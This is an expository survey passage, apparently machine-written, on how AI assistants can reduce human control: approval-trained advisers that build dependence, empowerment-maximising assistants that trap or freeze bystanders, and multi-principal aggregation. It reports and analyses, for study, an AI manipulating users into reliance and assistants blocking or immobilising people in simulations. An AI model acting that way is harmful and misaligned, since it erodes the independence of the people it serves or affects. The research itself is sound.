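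Blocking is a more robust reason for conflict, because a person who can't leave a corridor loses options whatever their goals are. It is less clear whether the AI would still gain from trapping someone if it had different goals. In the simulation, its rewards depend on where the human is, so trapping the human gives it control over the human's half of each joint position. An AI that cared only about its own location would gain little beyond a clear path.

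Harris and Suo call their evidence anecdotal. They ran hundreds of experiments and described a handful, all with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. In early tests, they found that the AI's behaviour during the human's training affected the results fairly strongly. They released their code, but nobody appears to have published a systematic replication. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a conceptual paper, objects that experiments like this one may create conditions that favour zero-sum competition. The objection is somewhat persuasive about the joint rewards and the frozen human, although unrelated goals are not zero-sum.

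### An adviser that can only talk

Critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney have questioned averaging over random goals in theorems about power-seeking. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, instead gives the person one set of values and the AI one narrow aim, which is to earn the person's approval. The AI can't move or block anything, and it affects the world only when the person follows its advice.

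The boxing tradition in AI safety treats a system as safe if its user is free to ignore it. Oberman objects that people can lose the habit of ignoring it. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check them at first, then stop checking, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

The model tracks a share ε of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. If the world is in state s and the adviser sends message m, the chance that the next state is s′ is a mixture of two processes:

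$$\Pr(s'\mid s,m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,T_0(s'\mid s)+\varepsilon\,D(s'\mid s,m).$$

T_0 describes what happens when the person does what they would have done anyway, and D what happens when they follow the message. The share itself then changes from round t to the next:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering messages would have a high η. If η is 0.1 every round and reliance doesn't fade, it grows from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27. The steps shrink because each round leaves less independent behaviour to convert. With fading, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ).

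Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee if the adviser sends the worst possible messages:

$$G_{\varepsilon}(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_{\varepsilon}(s;\pi,\sigma).$$

The person chooses a policy π for the rounds when they don't follow advice, and the adviser chooses its messages σ. V is the resulting value by the person's own standards, starting from state s. The calculation holds ε, the probability that the person follows advice, fixed. Suppose Ana can spend each day on a hard task worth 1 to her or an easy one worth nothing, and would always choose the hard one on her own. If she follows advice 30% of the time, an adviser that always recommends the easy task leaves her with an average of 0.7 a day. In this example her guarantee is 1 − ε, so it falls by the same amount as the adviser's share of her behaviour rises.

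The main lemma extends this beyond the example. If the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, more reliance never raises the guarantee, whatever the person values. In the proof, an adviser with 50% influence imitates one with 30% by using the extra 20 points to recommend what the person was already going to do. The more influential adviser can therefore do everything the other could, including whatever is worst for the person.

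The guarantee also falls when the adviser is kind. If it only recommends what Ana would have chosen herself, she loses nothing in practice, but her guarantee is still 1 − ε because she couldn't resist if the adviser changed. The porter is the extreme case. He wheels Ana to whichever room she wants, but she can't guarantee reaching any of them. Oberman takes this idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else *could* interfere with them at will. Anyone who finds it odd that trusting a good doctor makes a patient less powerful will disagree with the definition rather than the lemma.

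### When building reliance pays

The lemma doesn't explain why an adviser would want more influence. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser give it higher ratings, with approval rising by α for each unit of ε. In each round the adviser either gives its most helpful answer or sends a message that builds reliance but costs it c in immediate approval. If reliance doesn't fade, one such message adds αη(1 − ε) to approval in every later round. Building reliance is therefore worth the cost when

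$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\varepsilon)>c,$$

where γ is the adviser's discount factor. An impatient adviser never builds reliance. A patient one does so from the start, then stops when too little independent behaviour remains to repay the cost. The table uses α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, starting from no reliance.

| Patience γ | Rounds spent building reliance | Share of behaviour following advice at the end |
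|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 2 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 34% |
| 0.90 | 21 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 44 | 99% |

The same reward for approval can therefore produce a plain adviser in short relationships and a manipulative one in long ones. In another example, each message builds reliance ten times more slowly (η = 0.01) and γ is 0.95. If the person's reliance resets to zero after a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building first message can increase the adviser's reward in the 14 later rounds. The total gain is 0.097, just less than the loss of 0.1 from sending the message. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, so the best policy then starts with a reliance-building message. Without resets, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds and end up directing 47% of the person's behaviour.

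### Caps, resets and checks at launch

A check at launch can't rule this out, because it measures a quantity that later conversations change. Oberman considers a test of whether any single message shifts behaviour by more than the current level of influence allows. Every message passes, because the limit rises with the influence. That part of the theorem is nearly true by definition. A fixed limit on how far any message may shift behaviour would be stricter, but it would still miss messages that build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

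A permanent cap on ε, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose. The loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)². If the cap is 5% and γ is 0.9, the person can lose up to 5 out of a maximum possible value of 10, because small nudges add up over a long horizon.

A cap on influence can't undo the effects of past advice. Oberman gives an example with a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad state and an adviser pushes towards it in every round. With influence capped at 5%, the chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds is about 8%. Regular resets can remove the adviser's reason to build reliance, but they don't restore what the person has already lost either. Both safeguards would also take away some of the benefits of a helpful assistant with a long memory.

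As in the grid simulations, the human in this model adapts very little. When Ana doesn't follow the advice, she acts as if she hadn't read it. A real driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who uses messages this way can guarantee at least as much as one who doesn't. It is an open question whether the first person's guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows.

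In Oberman's model, the person's reliance grows at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad. Oberman leaves quality out on purpose so that the guarantee holds in both cases, but a person who stopped listening after being misled would be harder to capture. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) instead assumes that users learn how far to trust a tool from its successes and from watching other people use it.

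### Does reliance grow with use?

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. Participants' reported willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. This supports the idea that reliance grows with use, though the effect was small and the analysis exploratory. The study doesn't show that some messages build reliance faster than others. Personalisation lowered willingness in the first session and didn't make people accept impossible suggestions more often in a separate task.

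An AI assistant may also have considerable influence over people from the first conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that 75% of participants who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice, though some may have done so simply because they agreed with it. If a first conversation has this much effect, wiping the assistant's memory would not restore people's independence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice. Use may build reliance, or people who trust AI may use it more.

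There is better evidence that the style of the messages matters. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. People normally preferred advice from close friends and family, but the flattering AI reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The shift appeared early and persisted. In Oberman's equation, reliance levels off early only if it also fades quickly, and quick fading makes reliance less worth building.

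The assumption that reliance raises approval has some indirect support. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may have liked what the assistant said or wanted someone else to decide, so the ratings don't show that the same answer gets more approval as reliance grows.

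None of these studies varied how far ahead an AI plans. Nobody appears to have tested Oberman's central prediction, that an AI trained for approval will start encouraging users to rely on it once its relationships with them last long enough.

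## How help for one person can cost a bystander control

An adviser trained to win approval can gain by making its user dependent on it. Researchers have also built assistants with nearly the opposite objective, to give the user as much control over the world as possible. Such an assistant has no incentive to weaken its user, Ana. But its objective doesn't include Ben, who works along the same corridor. He is a bystander, someone the assistant affects but does not act for.

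### Helping without guessing the goal

In an assistance game, the assistant has to find out what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), because the assistant can guess wrong if people don't act as its model predicts or if their real goal isn't among those it considers. In one example, a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would open B and C. It would leave door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

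Du and colleagues therefore added the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

They tested this on a grid where a simulated person was hemmed in by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The table shows results over 100 random goals for a person who starts in the centre with a block on every side.

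| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

An assistant that was unsure or mistaken about the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The person then stopped beside the block and waited. This gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them got any further. The assistant that maximised empowerment avoided this trap but took more steps. (The step counts leave out failed runs, which makes goal inference look faster than it was.)

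In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues measured how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random continuations. Adding this measure to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Participants also reported more control, though that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions. When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else and so gets a lower score.

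Sampling random continuations works badly in more complicated worlds. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* learns two predictions of later states, one that uses the person's current action and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is how much knowing the action improves the prediction. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, this assistant and a simulated human partner scored 91 points. The partner and a randomly acting assistant scored 69, and the partner and an assistant using Du and colleagues' method scored 5.

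The same paper warns that keeping options open can conflict with what people want. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children. The paper also raises the question of whom to empower, since the method assumed only one human.

### Assistants that stop typing

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants based on language models. These assistants often start well but then go on to write a function the programmer didn't want. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

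The training data came from finished programs, each cut off at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of the original continuation at each possible length. The assistant learned from the longest opening stretch of that continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The threshold was one in sixteen for the version tested with people. The assistant therefore writes the predictable parts and leaves the rest to the programmer.

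The information a programmer's next word carries about the later text is at most the uncertainty about the word itself. A predictable word therefore has low effective empowerment, and the programmer loses little by leaving it to the assistant. But a word that is hard to predict doesn't always have high effective empowerment. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program.

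Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time. When asked which they would enjoy using more, 78% chose the assistant that stopped at decision points. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The study used two programming problems, and each participant worked alone.

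A programmer can reject any suggestion from a coding assistant before it takes effect, but coworkers who depend on the same code may not get that chance. Yang and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose infrastructure changes break other developers' workflows.

### Defining a bystander's loss

Work on bystanders began with a 2025 conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. It was motivated by care settings, where a robot that helps one person may share the room with relatives and caregivers. In November, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) followed with a full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which used hand-designed grid worlds to show that helping one person can reduce a bystander's control. They left the question of when this happens to future work.

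The revised paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has a fourth author, Claire Jie Zhang, and adds a theorem and many more environments. Under the November definition, a layout was disempowering if the user's empowerment rose during the assistant's training while the bystander's fell. The revised definition instead compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment.

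Let π_A be the trained assistant's policy and let E_B be the bystander's effective empowerment over the next H steps. Yang and colleagues add this up over everything that happens, with later moments counting for less:

$$J_B(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t E_B^H(S_t;\pi_A)\Big].$$

Bystander disempowerment is the shortfall from the reference policy:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A).$$

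The assistant disempowers the bystander if this number is positive. Training maximises the corresponding total for the user, J_U, and J_B has no effect on training.

In the corridor without a niche, suppose a random reference assistant leaves the box at Ana's end, at Ben's end and in the middle equally often. Counting options as before, Ben has 2, 0 and 1 bits in these cases, an average of 1 bit. An assistant that maximises Ana's empowerment keeps the box at Ben's end, leaving him 0 bits, so his disempowerment, D_B, is 1 bit per round. But if the box started at his end and the reference assistant does nothing, D_B is zero. Whether the same behaviour counts as disempowerment therefore depends on the reference.

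### The theorem

Yang and colleagues wanted to explain how single actions lead to such a loss. Let Q(s, a; π) be the total empowerment a person can expect if the assistant takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Let V(s; π) be the same total when the assistant follows π from the start. For each action, they define a gain for the user and a loss for the bystander:

$$g_U(s,a)=Q_U(s,a;\pi_A)-V_U(s;\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$
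$$\ell_B(s,a)=V_B(s;\pi_{\text{ref}})-Q_B(s,a;\pi_A).$$

An action is a local tradeoff if the gain is at least δ_U and the loss is at least δ_B, where both thresholds are positive. The quantity η measures how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant would in the same states. It sums these differences over the states the trained assistant visits, again giving later visits less weight.

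The theorem assumes that the bystander's gains from everything else are at most ε_out. If

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\varepsilon_{\text{out}},$$

then D_B is positive. The proof reasons that each tradeoff action costs the bystander at least δ_B, so the excess actions together cost at least ηδ_B, which is more than the bystander gains elsewhere.

### Can the losses be added up?

They can't, because each local loss is already a difference between two long-run totals. Adding the losses counts the same lost control several times.

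Suppose Ben is locked in his office. Ana's new assistant unlocks the door but leaves a heavy box in the corridor for the remaining ten rounds, because this suits Ana. With the box there, Ben has 1 bit of control per round. Moving it aside would be irreversible and would give him 2 bits per round from then on. The reference assistant would never have unlocked the door, but if it had found the door open, it would have moved the box at once. Ignoring discounting, Ben gets 10 bits in total with the new assistant and none with the reference assistant, so the new assistant has empowered him.

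The local losses, however, add up to 55 bits. With ten rounds left, leaving the box where it is makes Ben lose 10 bits, because he gets 10 from then on and would have got 20 with the reference assistant. With nine rounds left he loses 9, and so on down to 1. The only gain elsewhere is the 10 bits from unlocking the door. Since 55 is greater than 10, the argument wrongly implies that the assistant disempowered Ben. The theorem's cruder bound leads to the same wrong conclusion. If δ_B is 5, six of the ten rounds have a loss of at least 5, and 6 × 5 = 30 is still greater than 10.

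The bit that Ben lacks in the last round is part of the loss in all ten rounds. To count it once, each action has to be judged as a single departure from the reference policy, after which the assistant returns to that policy. The correct sum is

$$D_B=\sum_s d(s)\Big[E_B(s;\pi_{\text{ref}})-E_B(s;\pi_A)+\sum_a \pi_A(a\mid s)\big(V_B(s;\pi_{\text{ref}})-Q_B(s,a;\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big],$$

where d(s) is the discounted number of times the trained assistant visits state s. The first difference in the brackets is there because Ben's empowerment in a given state depends partly on what the assistant will do next. In the example, Ben's control depends only on the door and the box, so that difference is zero. Unlocking the door is worth 20 bits to him, and leaving the box costs 1 bit in each of ten rounds, which gives the right answer, a gain of 10. Oberman avoids double counting in a similar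 way when bounding how much value an adviser can cost a person. That proof switches from one process to the other one round at a time, so the differences add up to the total.

Read one way, the theorem can't fail. In the full proof by Yang and colleagues, the gains elsewhere are whatever remains after the tradeoff losses. For Ben that remainder would be 65 bits, since 55 minus 65 is −10, so the theorem's condition is not met and no false conclusion follows. But calculating the remainder requires the total change in Ben's empowerment, which the theorem was supposed to establish. Assuming that the remainder is small enough is almost the same as assuming that he was disempowered.

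The theorem also doesn't explain why helping Ana should hurt Ben. Whether an action counts as a tradeoff depends partly on Ana's gain, but the proof never uses that gain, so the same argument would apply to an assistant that harmed them both.

The word "tradeoff" is also misleading, because the definition compares Ana's gain with what the reference assistant would give her. It can therefore be met even when another action would have helped her just as much without hurting Ben. In one of the hand-designed grids, an assistant pushed a box along a hallway, which freed the user and shut the bystander in. The user would have done equally well if the assistant had stepped aside. The user's gain didn't require the bystander to lose influence, but the objective gave the assistant no reason to choose the harmless option.

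### Disempower-Grid

Each environment in Yang and colleagues' test suite, Disempower-Grid, is a grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. A person who reaches their goal gets one point, and the goal reappears somewhere else. Neither person's score depends directly on the other's, so any conflict comes from the space they share. The assistant can't see anyone's goal when it is maximising empowerment.

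The November experiments used assistants with four sets of abilities:

- pushing boxes next to it, but not pulling them back
- pushing and pulling boxes next to it
- moving any box on the grid, without having a body of its own
- moving any box and freezing the bystander for four time steps

In the example grid for each set, the bystander lost empowerment under all four goal-agnostic objectives that Yang and colleagues tried. The assistant that could only push helped the user less than the one that could also pull, but harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting an assistant's abilities can therefore make it less useful without protecting anyone else.

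Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the goal and a key in 110 versions of one floor plan. The bystander was worse off in all but four, where the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box into the position that blocked the way. This is close to a universal rule for that floor plan, but all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. They concluded that the layout of the space caused the disempowerment.

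The revised paper tests this more widely, on 400 generated layouts on five-by-five grids. It again uses four levels of assistant capability, and it now compares two objectives, maximising the user's empowerment and pursuing the user's goal. The share of layouts with disempowerment ranged from 27% to 96%, depending on capability and objective. The rates differed greatly between objectives even on the same layouts, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. This corrects the impression left by the 110 variations. A bottleneck makes the loss possible, but whether it happens also depends on the assistant's objective.

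### Four ways to lose control

An assistant with a body can stand on the bystander's goal. This reduces the bystander's empowerment only by removing one cell from the places the bystander can go. It can reduce the bystander's score much more, because no new goal appears until someone reaches the old one.

The assistant can also create a bottleneck, as in the corridor example, by moving a box out of the user's way and into a passage the bystander needs. Even if the assistant could pull the box back afterwards, it often has no incentive to, since the user is already free.

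In other layouts, the bystander starts out trapped and the assistant leaves them there. Failing to help counts as a loss compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the right box by accident, but not compared with an assistant that does nothing.

Freezing a bystander is the most direct way to take away their control. In the November experiments, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. One likely reason is that a person who can't move no longer adds noise to the user's future. Similarly, Ana has full control of the staircase light when Ben leaves his switch alone.

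In the revised experiments, the goal-inference assistant was the one that froze the bystander. The researchers give this assistant the user's goal, so it doesn't infer anything, and the freezing can't come from a wrong guess, which is the usual worry about goal inference. The assistant is rewarded when the user reaches the goal, and a bystander who wanders into a narrow passage can delay that. A box needs moving only once, but a bystander who is free to move can get in the way again at any time. Freezing the bystander somewhere harmless prevents this, and the objective doesn't penalize it. So knowing exactly what the user wants doesn't protect other people, and may give the assistant a stronger reason to stop them.

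If the bystander's empowerment also counts in the objective, the loss mostly disappears, but the user gets less help.

### How far the numbers reach

The layouts start with the user boxed in, so the assistant is useful from the beginning but has to rearrange the space before anything else can happen. The range from 27% to 96% is evidence that the effect is not limited to one floor plan, but it is not an estimate of how often a household robot would disempower somebody.

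A random assistant is also an odd baseline for a bystander's normal level of control, because in a real building the alternative to a trained assistant is usually no assistant at all. In the November experiments, the simulated people had learned to get around while a random assistant moved boxes near them, so the trained assistant's behaviour was new to them. This may have lowered the bystander's score for reasons that have little to do with lost options.

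Both people keep their policies fixed while the assistant learns. A real bystander might take another route, ask for the box back or unplug the machine. People might also give up on places that were often blocked, and losing those options would then affect their scores less, even though it restricted their freedom just as much. Yang and colleagues say they fixed people's behaviour to show that the effect arises even in the simplest case. It does, but how large it would be if people responded is unknown.

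The experiments measure empowerment over only three steps, although walking between opposite corners of an empty five-by-five grid takes eight. If Ben is in a dead-end passage whose exit is four steps away, closing the exit doesn't change his three-step empowerment. The loss appears only if he walks towards the exit. But a box right beside him can lower his empowerment considerably, even if the detour around it is short.

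The estimate is also narrower than the definition because it varies only the person's first action and has everyone else act at random. On an open grid, a person who chooses at random between four directions and standing still has 4.25 bits of influence over where they are three steps later, if all three moves count as their choices. If only the first move counts and the other two are treated as noise, the figure is 0.71 bits. A drop in the estimate still indicates that the person's next move matters less, but it doesn't measure the full effective empowerment in the theorem.

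### Why measures of side effects can miss the loss

AI safety researchers had already proposed ways to penalise an AI system for unwanted changes to the world. *Relative reachability* penalises the system for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises actions that change the system's own ability to pursue a set of additional goals. Heitzig and Potham object that both methods are based on the AI's abilities rather than those of the people around it.

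The table applies these ideas to four things an assistant could do to Ben, assuming that the assistant's additional goals concern only the positions of boxes.

| What the assistant does | Reachable states | Assistant's own abilities | Ben's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a box against his door and can't pull it back | Fewer | Reduced | Falls |
| Keeps a box against his door but could pull it back | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Falls |
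| Freezes him for four steps | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | Falls to zero while he is frozen |
| Carries him around, whatever he does | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls to zero |

Both older measures work in the first case because the change is permanent. In the second, Ben can still get out, but only if the assistant lets him. Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that empowerment reflects this dependence.

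Their experiments test only part of this advantage. Because the estimate assumes everyone else acts at random, it mainly reflects where the assistant has put the boxes and whether it has frozen someone, and largely leaves out how the assistant would respond to Ben's next move. It would therefore understate the harm from an assistant that always stepped into his path, at least until the assistant was standing in it.

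A person-centred version of reachability would narrow the gap. Heitzig and Potham describe their measure of whether a person can attain a goal as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. This measure would register the box at Ben's door if the assistant's policy was to leave it there. But it would miss the loss if the assistant carried Ben to all his goals, as with the porter who wheeled Ana through every room.

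Effective empowerment can also miss a loss of control. It is already zero for a person who always goes to the same room, so an assistant could lock every other room without lowering it, whereas a count of reachable rooms would fall. The experiments partly avoid this problem because their estimate includes actions that the person might never choose.

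## One assistant serving several people who want different things

The assistants that trapped a bystander had objectives that included only the user. Suppose Ben also becomes a principal, so one assistant acts for both him and Ana. The assistant then needs a rule for what to do when they want different things.

### Why add payoffs up?

The standard rule is to maximise a weighted sum of the principals' payoffs. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it in 1955. His theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It assumes that Ana, Ben and the assistant agree on the probabilities and that each ranks prospects in line with expected utility theory. That means each can assign every outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.

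The last condition is respect for unanimity. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the assistant must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone. Under these conditions, there are positive weights w such that the assistant's utility is

$$U = w_A u_A + w_B u_B + \text{constant}.$$

The theorem, as stated in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, includes the "strictly higher" clause, which makes the weights positive. An assistant that gave Ben a weight of zero could block his door even when this didn't benefit Ana.

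*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with gifts of fruit. An assistant chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both Ana and Ben an apple and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives only Ana an apple and tails gives only Ben one. Each person has a 50% chance of an apple either way and doesn't mind which toss the assistant uses, so the assistant must be indifferent too. If giving nobody an apple has a value of zero, then the value of giving both an apple must equal the value of giving only Ana one plus the value of giving only Ben one.

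The weights come from a similar step. If Ana is indifferent between an apple and a 40% chance of her favourite fruit, and Ben is unaffected, the assistant must value giving Ana the apple 40% as much as giving her the favourite fruit.

Anyone who cares about equality may object to the coin tosses, since the second toss always leaves one person with an apple and the other without. To reject the conclusion, they have to give up either unanimity about prospects or part of expected utility theory, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who have done one or the other. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) shows that if the assistant violates the unanimity conditions by no more than a fixed amount, its utility is still within half that amount of some weighted sum of the people's utilities.

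### Weights as shares of control

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change what the assistant chooses, so we can scale them to add up to one. Ana's weight can then rise only if Ben's falls. Control over the assistant is therefore constant-sum, even when the payoffs are not. For example, if Ana and Ben care only about having lunch together, an assistant that books the room will serve both equally well with any weights.

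A player's share of the results can differ from their share of the weight. In the lunch game with different favourites, meeting is worth 2 to a player in their own favourite room and 1 in the other. If Ana's weight is w, booking the east room, her favourite, is worth 1 + w and booking the west room is worth 2 − w. Ana therefore gets her favourite room every day whether her weight is 0.51 or 0.99. At 0.5 the rooms tie, so taking turns and always booking the east room are both optimal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests adjusting the payoffs slightly to break such ties.

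The weights also depend on the units. If Ana's payoffs are recorded in half points, her numbers double, and an assistant that weighted Ana and Ben equally must now give Ana one third and Ben two thirds to behave the same way. Calling equal weights fair therefore assumes some way of comparing Ana's payoffs with Ben's, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### When principals disagree about the facts

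Harsanyi's theorem requires shared probabilities. Critch asked what two principals should have a machine do if they want different things and also disagree about how the world works. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, where no change would make things better for one principal without making them worse for the other, with each principal judging by their own beliefs.

Critch proved that under such a policy the machine must, at every step, choose the action that maximises

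$$w_A P_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[u_A] + w_B P_B(o)\,\mathbb{E}_B[u_B].$$

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and P_A(o) is the probability that Ana's original beliefs gave to those observations, given the machine's actions. The machine judges how well an action serves Ana by her beliefs and how well it serves Ben by his, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better. If Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, their probabilities are always equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

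After an observation, Ana's share of the weight becomes

$$w_A' = \frac{w_A P_A(o)}{w_A P_A(o) + w_B P_B(o)}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. It is as if the machine were estimating the probability that it is in a world where Ana's beliefs are true and only her payoffs count, rather than in the equivalent world for Ben.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.3. If it rains, the products of weight and probability are 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing each by their total of 0.60 gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second rainy day after the same forecasts would raise Ana's weight to 0.9. If the first day is dry instead, Ana's weight falls to 0.125 and Ben's rises to 0.875.

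Ana and Ben can both find this attractive because each expects, by their own forecasts, to end up with a weight of about 0.69, although the two weights total only 1.

In Critch's example, Ana and Ben own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. An even split is best as long as Ana's weight is between one third and two thirds. If the robot divides the cake after seeing the weather, the new weights fall outside that range, so Ana gets the whole cake if it rains and Ben gets it if it doesn't. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 90%, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Ben thinks the chance of no rain is 70%, so he expects 0.7 × 30 = 21. Both prefer this to the 20 from an even split.

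No fixed weights can do as well for both people. With weights in the middle range, the assistant always splits the cake, and with any others, one person gets at most half a cake regardless of the weather. Critch and Russell (2017) prove this in *Servant of Many Masters* for a version in which the two people disagree about the cake's colour and each expects a utility of 27.

But the bet produces a total payoff of only 30 in any weather, whereas an even split produces 40. Whatever the true chance of rain, at least one of them would do better on average with the split, so they agree on the bet only because at least one of them has the odds wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that an assistant should respect a unanimous choice when it rests on conflicting beliefs. Critch might reply that an assistant that refuses a bet both owners want is less attractive to them, and he and Russell wanted to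 make shared systems attractive enough that people, companies or countries would not build competing ones.

### Would the loser keep to the deal?

If it rains, Ben gets no cake from a deal that he valued at 21 the day before. He needn't think he misjudged the weather, since he gave rain a 30% chance. But he will want to withdraw and insist on half the cake if he can, and Ana will want to do the same on a dry day. If both can withdraw, the only deal that will last is an even split, and Ana loses an expected gain of 7 and Ben an expected gain of 1. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

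In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated how a principal can lose influence over a shared agent. The agent crossed a frozen lake for two principals who wanted it to reach different squares. The first believed that every move would succeed, and the second that one move in five would slip. The agent initially headed for the second principal's square, but turned towards the first's after eight successful moves in a row.

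At each step, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey according to the losing principal's beliefs. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In another run, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight dropped to zero at once and could never recover, because each update multiplies the current weight.

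Desai and colleagues worry that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation at such moments. Their simulated principals could not quit, so the experiment shows when the temptation arises but not whether people would act on it.

Both people also need a reason to accept the deal. A policy that serves only Ana is Pareto-optimal, but Ben would do better to buy his own assistant. Critch lists this among the open problems, along with the possibility that people will misreport their beliefs. In the cake example, Ben gains by misreporting. If he claims to give rain a 50% chance, Ana's weight after rain rises only to 0.64, which is too low for her to get the whole cake. Ben then gets half the cake if it rains and all of it if it doesn't. By his real forecast he expects 27 instead of 21, while Ana expects only 18, less than she would get from an even split.

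Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other. Without that assumption, if Ana suspects that Ben has seen a weather report she hasn't, she should reconsider her forecast before betting on it. Critch suggests she might even give up some of her weight in the assistant's decisions in exchange for his information.

### Learning from several people at once

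In an assistance game with one principal, the human and the robot share a payoff, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. In the multi-principal version that Fickinger and colleagues introduced in 2020, the robot tries to maximise a combination of everyone's payoffs, usually the sum, while each human cares only about their own. A human may therefore gain by teaching the robot something false.

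When a robot takes people's demonstrations at face value, they can benefit from exaggerating. Suppose a robot chooses a temperature by averaging the settings people show it. Ben sets the thermostat to 17 degrees. Ana wants 21, but if she sets it to 21, the robot will choose 19. If she sets it to 25 instead, the robot will choose 21.

In a follow-up paper later that year, Fickinger and colleagues show that misleading demonstrations also work against a widely used family of methods for learning from demonstrations. These methods choose a policy that matches the average features of what people did. A strategic person can quickly calculate which misleading demonstration serves them best, so computational difficulty doesn't protect these methods from manipulation.

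### Gibbard's theorem

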